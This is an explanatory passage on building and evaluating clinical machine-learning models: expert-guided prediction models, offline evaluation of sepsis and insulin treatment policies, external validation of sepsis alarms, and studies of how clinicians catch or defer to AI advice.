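The first model did surprisingly well, and the question about a brain bleed helped explain why. Doctors usually learn of a bleed from a CT scan, and the model was meant to help them decide whether to order one. The team found that many children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. Another question was only whether the note mentioned a coma score, which depends on how staff write notes. The team removed children with an existing diagnosis or scan result and told the agent to ask about the patient rather than the note. Of the remaining children, 304 had a brain injury.

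In round 2, a normal coma score raised the predicted risk, which makes no clinical sense. The team then required each weight's sign to match the direction given by the language model. This resembles a monotonic constraint, except that the directions came from the language model instead of a survey of clinicians.

The round 3 model had sensible questions and signs, so the team compared the two campuses. The AUC was 0.93 in Oakland and 0.71 in Mission Bay. Oakland, a trauma centre that receives more serious cases, had supplied three-quarters of the patients, and loss of consciousness was a much better predictor there than in Mission Bay. For round 4, the team gave the campuses equal weight in training. The weight for loss of consciousness fell from 4.34 to 1.58, so a "yes" now multiplied the odds of a brain injury by about 5 instead of 77. The AUC stayed at 0.93 in Oakland and rose to 0.80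 in Mission Bay.

The overall AUC rose by only 0.01 in that round, so a team that looked only at that figure would have missed both the problem and the improvement. The Mission Bay figures are imprecise because they come from a small share of the patients. They also don't come from untouched data, because the team saw results on held-out patients on its review page and changed the weights in response to the gap. The figure of 0.80 isn't an external result either, because both campuses were in the training data.

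Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped develop HACHI, write in *More Than "Means to an End"* that no purely automated system would have chosen to reweight the campuses for fairness. That seems too strong, since a routine report for each site would reveal the gap and a program could be set to correct it. People would still have to decide that both campuses should count equally. Sivaraman and colleagues also suggest that the team might have caught the data leak earlier if everyone had been able to see when each note was written.

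### The kidney-injury model

Feng and colleagues' second model predicts kidney injury in the week after general surgery from the answers to ten yes-no questions about the anaesthetist's notes. The team assembled 800 patients with the injury and 800 without it, plus a later set of patients from April to December 2024.

| Model | AUC, main period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
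| Round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 30 risk factors listed once by an AI tool | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The largest gain came when the team told the agent to consider the type of surgery as well as the patient. This was useful clinical advice, but it also lifted a restriction, since the default instructions had asked only about patients. For round 3, the team asked for precise definitions, such as a heart rate above 100 instead of a fast one. The AUC rose in the main period but not in the later one. Precise definitions may still be worthwhile because they make two clinicians more likely to give the same answer for the same patient. The anaesthetist on the team had suspected that medications would help, but none of the final ten questions is mainly about a drug.

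The later results are the better evidence that the changes improved the model, because these patients came from a period the model hadn't trained on, although they were from the same medical centre. Feng and colleagues also found no significant benefit from letting the agent search longer by itself, so extra computing time alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

### What a comparison without experts would need

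None of these projects repeated the full procedure without experts. For scored rules, the most useful comparison would be with shuffled scores. The builder would randomly reassign the experts' scores among the rules, apply the same penalties or removals, refit the model, and repeat this several hundred times. Each shuffled version would lose as many rules as the real one, so if the real scores did clearly better, the experts' knowledge would have to be the reason. The experts would not need to spend any more time on this.

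Other comparisons would test particular explanations:

| Possible explanation | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Refitting improved the extubation model | Refit all 46 rules with ridge regression |
| Any removal of unstable rules would help | Remove the same number with an automatic stability check |
| New thresholds improved the alarm | Search for new thresholds for the 389 rules without expert changes |
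| The penalty made up for a fault in the data | Correct the coma scores, add intubation as an input and refit without expert scores |
| HACHI needed feedback, but not from clinicians | Let a language model review each round, with standard checks for leaks, signs and site differences |

The choice of data matters as much as the comparison. The builder has to decide how many rules to drop or how large to make λ. Gennatas and colleagues point out that if the validation patients resemble the training patients and there are enough of them, tuning will set λ to 0 and discard the experts' answers. The builder therefore needs to tune on data from one outside hospital and test on data from another that played no part in any modelling decision. Several test hospitals would be better, because a confidence interval based on patients in one unit doesn't show how much the gain would vary between units.

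A fair test would also need more than one panel of experts. HACHI used one clinical team per model, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have reached a different result. Sivaraman and colleagues write that the benefit of involving experts is still hard to measure, partly because open-ended work on data has no agreed standard of correctness. Repeating the rule ratings would be much easier, because the extubation survey took a median of 20 minutes.

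## Testing a treatment policy before patients depend on it

Old records don't show how patients would have fared under a different treatment, so developers can't score a treatment policy on them as directly as a prediction model. Reinforcement learning normally fills this gap by trial and error, but in intensive care an untrained policy would give drugs almost at random, and a trained one may still have learned something false. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (Li, Liu and Kang, 2026) notes that such trial and error is rarely ethical, so researchers judge most medical policies from records of other people's decisions. The claimed benefits can be large. One of the 21 intensive care projects reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) used simulated patient histories built from the records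 to estimate that better blood-sugar targets would cut 90-day mortality from 31% to 24.7%.

### Weighting the patients who happened to match

The usual method of offline evaluation is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded care resembles what the new policy would have done. The weight of patient i is

wᵢ = product over all steps t of π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

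where π_new(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action aₜ in state sₜ, and π_old(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the clinicians took it. If Gᵢ is the patient's total discounted reward, then

estimated value = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Dividing by the sum of the weights makes this weighted importance sampling, which gives steadier estimates than ordinary importance sampling but introduces some bias.

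Suppose the new policy gives a vasopressor to everyone with low blood pressure, and the records contain 20 such patients and one decision for each.

| Blood pressure | Patients | Received the drug | Survivors among those who received it | Weight of each treated patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |
| Slightly low | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1/0.2 = 5 |

Patients who didn't receive the drug have a weight of zero. Six of the ten treated patients survived, but 60% is too low an estimate because clinicians mostly treated the sicker group. The weighted estimate is (4 × 1.25 + 2 × 5) / (8 × 1.25 + 2 × 5), or 75%. This is the right average for a population in which half the patients have very low pressure and half slightly low pressure.

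However, the estimate for the milder group depends on two people. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures this problem. Here it is 400/62.5, so the 20 records are equivalent to about 6.4 equally weighted patients.

The number of patient records that match a policy throughout falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. If a fixed policy agrees with recorded care half the time at each of ten steps, and the agreements are independent, only 1 in 1,024 records matches it at every step. That leaves about 17 patients from a database of 17,000, compared with about 5,900 if the agreement at each step were 90%. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report that a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen for one sepsis policy. They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining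 existing practice rather than discovering new treatments.

A policy can account for this shortage while it learns. In *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020) sample many models of how patients respond, all plausible given the records. Their program departs from the clinicians' usual action only if the alternative looks better in nearly every sample. At a risk level of 5%, 97 samples out of 100 would be enough, but 90 would not. Where clinicians almost always do the same thing, there is little data on the alternatives, so the policy keeps the usual treatment.

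### What the records leave out

Importance sampling corrects only for recorded differences between patients, but clinicians also respond to what they see at the bedside. Suppose 200 patients have identical readings, but 100 of them are visibly deteriorating and nobody records it. A drug lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points in both groups, and clinicians give it to 90% of the deteriorating patients and 10% of the others.

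| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating | 36 of 90 | 5 of 10 |
| Stable | 1 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| All, as the records show them | 37 of 100 | 23 of 100 |

Because of hidden confounding, a model trained on these records would estimate that the drug kills patients, even though it helps all of them. A million more records of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in that wrong estimate. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data had a similar cause, but those records omitted the extra care rather than the extra illness. Gottesman and colleagues point out that a series of decisions makes the problem worse, because each decision can be confounded and also affects later ones.

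Even a perfect estimate is of little use if the reward is wrong. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a policy rewarded only for reaching a blood-pressure target could cause long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor. Rewarding only survival avoids this, but the learner then gets a single signal after dozens of decisions.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known test case is the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis with fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it on records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units.

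The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and assigned the measurements at each step to one of 750 states. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 possible actions. The program counted how often each action moved patients from one state to another, ignoring any transition seen fewer than five times. It then calculated which action had the best long-run result in each state, scoring 90-day survival as +100 and death as −100. The researchers built 500 versions and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound.

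On the outside data, where the outcome was survival to hospital discharge, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the clinicians. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time.

The estimate of 84.5 looks too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, a survivor's reward at the end of 18 four-hour steps is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3, and slightly more if the record is shorter. Taken literally, the estimate means that almost no one would have died, but 16.4% of the group did. The clinicians' score of 56.9 is about what that death rate implies.

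A likelier explanation is that a few survivors whose treatment matched the policy dominated the estimate. Komorowski and colleagues assumed that the policy takes its recommended action only 99% of the time, to avoid discarding patients whose treatment didn't match. But if the other 24 actions share the remaining 1% equally, a single mismatch still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal.

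They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened. But this compares different patients, and someone whose blood pressure doesn't respond to treatment may need extreme doses and is also more likely to die.

### A policy that gives no drugs

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted that a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the clinicians did in most of the original paper's 500 versions. They argued that the scoring method rewards inaction on stable patients and gives little weight to difficult cases in which the policy disagrees with the clinicians.

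In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues explained that the no-drug policy can match only patients who received neither drug, and that these patients are the healthiest. They argued that the same bias does not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than the clinicians did.

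The reply explains the odd result but doesn't show that the scoring method is reliable. Importance sampling is supposed to correct for untreated patients being healthier by giving more weight to the few sick ones who went untreated. If a plainly dangerous policy still scores higher than real care, then either too few sick patients went untreated or the 750 states grouped together patients whose illness differed in severity. Both problems could also affect the AI Clinician's score, even if they don't push the AI Clinician towards giving no drugs.

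Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the policy because they couldn't yet get the original code. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours when the mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a single example from a different model. Jeter and colleagues' model used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so it couldn't learn when to avoid starting them. The objection is fair, and the example is weak evidence about the original policy.

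The criticism of the four-hour steps is stronger. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and return to normal within one step. The summary of that step would then show an acceptable pressure and a drug, and the learner might learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours is "quite coarse".

They defended the policy's safety by reporting that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation. Its recommendations therefore had precedent in those states, but in the others, nearly a third of the total, it recommended something clinicians had done at most 5% of the time. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device that recommends doses directly.

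### Penalising dangerous decisions

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, asked what the policy does when some choices are clearly dangerous. The team, which included Komorowski, used clinical opinion and the literature to define four hazards. The table shows how often clinicians made each hazardous decision in a version of the Boston data with 984,269 decision points. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has.

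| Situation | Hazardous decision | Clinicians' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low arterial and central venous pressure | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal arterial pressure, but signs of too much fluid | Highest fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

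The team then added a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision and retrained the policy. In total, clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians. The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because the new reward subtracts penalties that the old one didn't.

This is a modest improvement for a policy trained specifically to avoid these decisions. The penalty was a soft constraint, and a hard limit would have prevented the remaining 18,929. The training penalty and the test also used the same four definitions, so the result can't show whether the policy became safer in other ways.

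Intensive care staff left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, but probably not through carelessness. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, and suggest that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. If so, some of the "hazardous" decisions were reasonable, and a policy that avoids them all would overtreat. Even so, a list of hazards gives reviewers something specific to check, which a single value estimate doesn't.

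### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Each hour, their policy decides whether to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. They trained it on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The reward combined survival with lactate, blood pressure, organ failure and the norepinephrine dose.

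The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the outside patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. It would also have started at a lower norepinephrine dose, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the policy. The group also reported how this result changed under other assumptions:

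| Analysis | Odds ratio for death when care matched the policy |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, Pittsburgh data | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal weights for all parts of the reward | Not significant |

Some of this sensitivity is expected. Over 120 hourly steps, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves a final reward with 30% of its weight, while 0.95 leaves 0.2%, so the two settings define different goals. It is more worrying that the effect disappeared when the reward weights were equal, because nobody knows the correct weights.

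Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that a hidden factor could explain the main result if it were linked to both matching the policy and surviving by a factor of about 1.46, which is not a very strong link. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control, and patients who received one kind of care promptly may also have received other kinds promptly.

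Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis offer little support for a large benefit. They found no significant effect on mortality, according to The Bottom Line's critical appraisal *OVISS*, but they didn't test this policy's timing. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study's result doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

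Randomised trials now provide a fairer test of the AI Clinician's general preference for earlier vasopressors and less fluid. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review from September 2026, found two that were adequately powered, and neither showed better survival. Observational studies had conflicting results, which the review attributes partly to differences in how sick the patients were. The trials applied one strategy to everyone, so a policy that identifies which patients benefit could still help. But their results make it less plausible that a general shift towards vasopressors would produce gains as large as the AI Clinician's score implied.

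*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial, VASSPR, that addresses the vasopressin question more directly. Hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and at 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial compares fixed thresholds and does not test a learned policy. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, still describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective.

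### Insulin dosing on real patients

In 2023, Guangyu Wang and colleagues reported a trial in which a reinforcement learning system called RL-DITR guided insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The patients' average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. In 2024, Jafar and colleagues reported simulated and clinical results of reinforcement learning for people who inject insulin several times a day.

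The 2023 trial had no comparison group, so hospital meals and closer attention may have caused part of the fall. The trial shows that such a system can be tried on patients, but it doesn't show that the system works better than good care.

Insulin dosing is easier to test than sepsis treatment. A dose takes effect within hours, staff can measure the result with a drop of blood, and they can usually treat low glucose with sugar if they catch it early. Researchers also understand glucose well enough to simulate it. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of automated insulin delivery. Sepsis has no simulator of comparable quality, and researchers can't trace a death weeks later to one dose.

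Quick feedback can also be dangerous, because glucose is only a stand-in for health. In the NICE-SUGAR trial of 2009, intensive care patients assigned to tight glucose control had better readings than the other patients, but more of them died (27.5% against 24.9%). A policy rewarded for glucose alone could have learned the harmful strategy and passed every test based on glucose.

### Why a sepsis alarm also needs outside tests

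Errors in a prediction model can reach patients too. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis. The company had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and found an AUC of 0.63.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the model had a sensitivity (recall) of 33% and a precision of 12%. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would warn about 33, and staff would also have to deal with about 240 false alarms.

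Epic revised the model in 2022. It advised hospitals to train the new version on their own data and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection, so a model that uses the order can score well by flagging infections that doctors already suspect.

A model's measured performance also depends on when its predictions are made. In 2024, another Michigan team tested Epic's model using only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and found an AUC of 0.62. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis, performance fell to about chance. External validation should therefore test a model at a new hospital, using predictions made early enough for a warning to be useful.

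A prospective study of TREWS, another sepsis alarm, covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. But the study didn't randomise how quickly clinicians responded. They may have responded faster to patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat, so the study can't show that the alarm caused the whole difference.

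### From records to a trial

A sensible order of tests starts with those that put no patient at risk. Each reveals errors that the earlier ones miss.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Old records | Coding faults, dangerous recommendations, actions with little data behind them, failure at other hospitals | The effect of unrecorded differences between patients, or of treatments that clinicians never gave |
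| Simulation | Series of reasonable steps that end badly, or ways of earning reward without helping the patient | Errors in the simulator itself |
| Silent running | Late or missing data, changes in practice, recommendations that come too late | Whether following the advice helps |
| Supervised use | Advice that staff can't carry out or recognise as unsafe, and added workload | Errors that staff share, or effects on survival without a comparison group |
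| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better on average | Rare harms, or performance after practice changes |

A simulation is only as accurate as its model of the patient. When Komorowski and colleagues simulated the clinicians' own policy, the predicted mortality was 22.47% and the actual mortality was 22.5%. This comparison is useful for catching programming errors. But the simulator had learned from patients treated under that policy, so the close match is little evidence of how well it would predict outcomes under a different one.

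In silent running, the system receives live data and stores its recommendations where clinicians can't see them. This would expose one weakness of the AI Clinician's original evaluation. The records listed each laboratory result under the time staff took the sample, so the policy had some results before any clinician could have seen them. At the bedside, it would have to make recommendations without them. Silent running also shows how often the policy's recommendations would change from one hour to the next. Frequent changes could make the policy impossible to follow.

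Supervised use lets a clinician accept or reject each recommendation. Researchers can test this on written cases before trying it with real patients, as *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) did with critical care physicians. A clinician's approval doesn't prove that the advice is right. Researchers also need to record what the policy recommended and what the patient received, since the two will often differ.

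Only a randomised trial deals with hidden confounding, because chance decides who gets the policy, so unrecorded differences between the groups tend to balance out. A trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 41% to 36%. Even then, if the policy fatally harmed one patient in 2,000, there would be nearly an even chance that no such death occurred among the 1,500 patients who received it.

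A successful trial also applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a policy may stop working at the same hospital within a year if treatment standards change. Retraining creates a new policy, which should at least repeat the tests on records, in simulation and in silent running before it advises anyone. The hospital also needs to keep comparing outcomes after the trial, preferably with some units or periods still using ordinary care, so it can tell a failing policy from a sicker group of patients.

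## What human reviewers catch and miss

Even a policy that has passed every test will sometimes give bad advice, so most plans for using one in a hospital leave the final decision to a clinician. Experts can check a learned system before release and during use, and each check is better at catching different errors. Before release, reviewers have time to read the model's curves or rules and try it on many cases. They can find a pattern such as the asthma rule, but they never meet the patients. During use, a clinician checks one recommendation for one patient. The clinician may notice something the records omit, such as a patient who looks worse than the readings suggest, but can tell little from a single prediction about the rule behind it.

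A mistake in release review, such as the expert's backwards reading of the diabetes rule, can affect every patient until someone corrects it. An error missed at the bedside affects one patient, but clinicians have to repeat that check thousands of times, often after a long run of good advice.

### Four premises

The case for a human check is simple. A learned system will sometimes recommend something harmful, but a qualified person sees each recommendation before anyone acts on it, so the harm doesn't reach the patient. This conclusion needs four premises:

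1. The reviewer sees that something is wrong.
2. The reviewer has the time and information to judge the advice.
3. The reviewer trusts their own judgement enough to object.
4. The objection changes what happens to the patient.

Suppose each of the four premises holds for 90% of the harmful recommendations for which the earlier premises held. The check then stops 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of harmful recommendations, and about a third reach patients. Most experiments measure only the final result, so a poor catch rate alone can't show which premise failed, although the experiment's design often suggests an answer.

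### Seeing the error

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial in which some of the advice came from deliberately biased models. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* is the university's account of the trial. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure with help from a model that rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half of them also saw a heat map showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. Without a model, participants were right about 73% of the time.

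| Advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 |

One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs such as low bone density, which is common in old age but isn't evidence of pneumonia. Such heat maps didn't restore the clinicians' accuracy. To benefit from one, a clinician had to work out what the highlighted area meant, recognise it as irrelevant and discount the prediction.

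If these figures carried over to practice, the ordinary model without heat maps would stop helping on average once about a fifth of cases came with biased advice. Below that share, a hospital with few patients over 80 could see a small overall gain that hid worse diagnoses for its oldest patients.

Explanations may add little even when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation wasn't statistically significant.

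Reviewers did much better in an experiment with more obvious errors. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, and for each one:

- assessed the patient and chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour
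- saw what was supposedly an AI system's recommendation, then chose the doses again
- stated whether they would stop the recommendation if the system were about to carry it out automatically.

Festor and colleagues made up all six recommendations. Two were unsafe, meaning an extreme over- or underdose of one or both drugs. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%), or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have stopped the advice. The researchers acknowledge that such extreme doses may have inflated the catch rate.

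The on-screen explanations don't seem to have been what alerted physicians to the errors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the 19 physicians whose eye movements they could record. The physicians averaged 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, which wasn't a significant difference, although the group was too small to rule out a real one. Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they looked at it. Asking hospital staff whether explanations help could therefore produce a misleading answer.

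### Time and information

The physicians in the simulation had no time pressure and no other patients, and the researchers had allowed about seven minutes per case. Even so, after seeing unsafe advice, the physicians didn't look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. They may not have needed to, since they had just assessed the patient and the doses were extreme. A subtler error, such as a recommendation that relied on an old lactate result, would have required them to recheck the data.

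*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to a system when its output is difficult to verify. This is a problem for treatment policies because the advice that could help most is often the hardest to verify. A policy can improve on current practice only if it sometimes recommends something the clinician would not have done.

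Nobody knows the best doses for treating sepsis, and the physicians' first prescriptions varied widely even though they all had the same information. A reviewer can recognise a wildly wrong dose, but can't tell whether a moderately unusual one is an improvement or a mistake. Only a trial could settle that, so giving the reviewer more time wouldn't help.

### Trusting one's own judgement

Reviewers can also have the skill to find the right answer and still give way. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the share of scans that the radiologists rated correctly:

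| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the scans wrong when the tool's suggestion was wrong. The gap in accuracy between scans with correct and wrong suggestions overstates the harm from the wrong ones, because the correct ones helped. The tool was wrong on 12 of 40 scans. A hospital would hope for fewer errors, but rarer errors would give radiologists less reason to stay alert.

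This tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions is called automation bias, and training in the use of AI doesn't remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course. They diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower.

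The newsletter AI-Rx reports a diagnostic score of 84.9% for the error-free group and about 14 points less for the other group. For the leading diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points. AI-Rx presents this as the effect of using AI, but both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the comparison combines the harm from bad suggestions with the loss of good ones. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial also can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

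*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study that compared 223 health professionals' decisions with and without AI advice. Correct advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

Reviewers can also do worse by trusting a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which wasn't a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who had the model either didn't get the same answers from it or didn't use them, so human review removed most of the model's advantage from the final answers.

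A reviewer's objection doesn't prove that the system was wrong. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case of a 75-year-old who has a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the physician prefers to monitor the patient. The system can draw on the outcomes of many similar patients, while the physician knows that this patient is stable and afraid of bleeding after a bad experience with the drugs. The guidelines allow either choice.

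Pozzi and colleagues reject any fixed rule for such cases, whether to follow the system, overrule it or ask a second physician, because both sides may be partly right or both wrong. If Pozzi and colleagues are right, a hospital can't judge how well its human review works by counting how often clinicians overrule the system. It would need to examine what happened in those cases.

### Changing the outcome

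Advice can affect treatment even when the clinician rejects it. Festor and colleagues measured its influence as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose),

so 0 means that the physician ignored the advice and 1 means that they adopted it fully. Suppose a physician first chooses a vasopressor dose of 0.20, sees a recommendation of 0.80 and settles on 0.26. The influence is 0.06/0.60, or 0.1. The physician might stop the recommendation as unsafe and still give 30% more of the drug than they had planned.

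Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of the 228 cases. Safe and unsafe advice didn't differ significantly in how much they influenced physicians, but unsafe advice was further from normal practice, so the same influence meant a larger change. The average shift in vasopressor dose was 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for senior help, which would have limited the harm if a senior colleague was available.

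Colleagues can also persuade a reviewer to drop an objection. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. This is a small number, but real pressure from a colleague or manager could be stronger than the nurse's.

Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. The table applies the simulation's rates to 1,000 recommendations.

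| Unsafe recommendations | Unsafe, stopped | Unsafe, accepted | Safe, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 261 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 8 | 2 | 287 |

In the second row, about 97% of the objections are to safe advice. These objections may be harmless when the physician's own dose is just as good. But if staff learn that their objections are usually unnecessary, they may object less, and a hospital might discourage objections to save time.

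Stopping one recommendation doesn't repair the model, which will make the same one for the next similar patient. The hospital has to collect the objections and pass them to people who can examine the model, so that errors found at the bedside prompt another review of the whole system.

### Designs that may help

Asking clinicians for their own decision before showing them the advice is a promising safeguard, because they can compare the two and any change is recorded. The intensive care simulation used this order and had a high catch rate. The mammogram experiment had a much lower one, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that the order matters. In the simulation, for example, Festor and colleagues made a third of the advice unsafe and told physicians beforehand that nobody had tested the tool in live use.

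*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) had 50 physicians propose a plan before they used an AI system. It randomised only whether the patient in the video was a white man or a Black woman, so it did not directly test the effect of deciding first. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to see the AI's advice before or after they decide.

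The evidence is better for easy access to a second opinion. In the simulation, junior physicians asked for one in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. With these requests included, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe advice and seniors 91%. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior staff might use some tools only when a senior colleague is available. Ideally, the second physician would assess the patient before hearing the recommendation, because the same advice could otherwise mislead both physicians.

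The timing of advice may matter too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a system that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. The paper reports a sign of overreliance and argues that the value of such tools depends on both the quality of the model and how the tools fit into physicians' reasoning.

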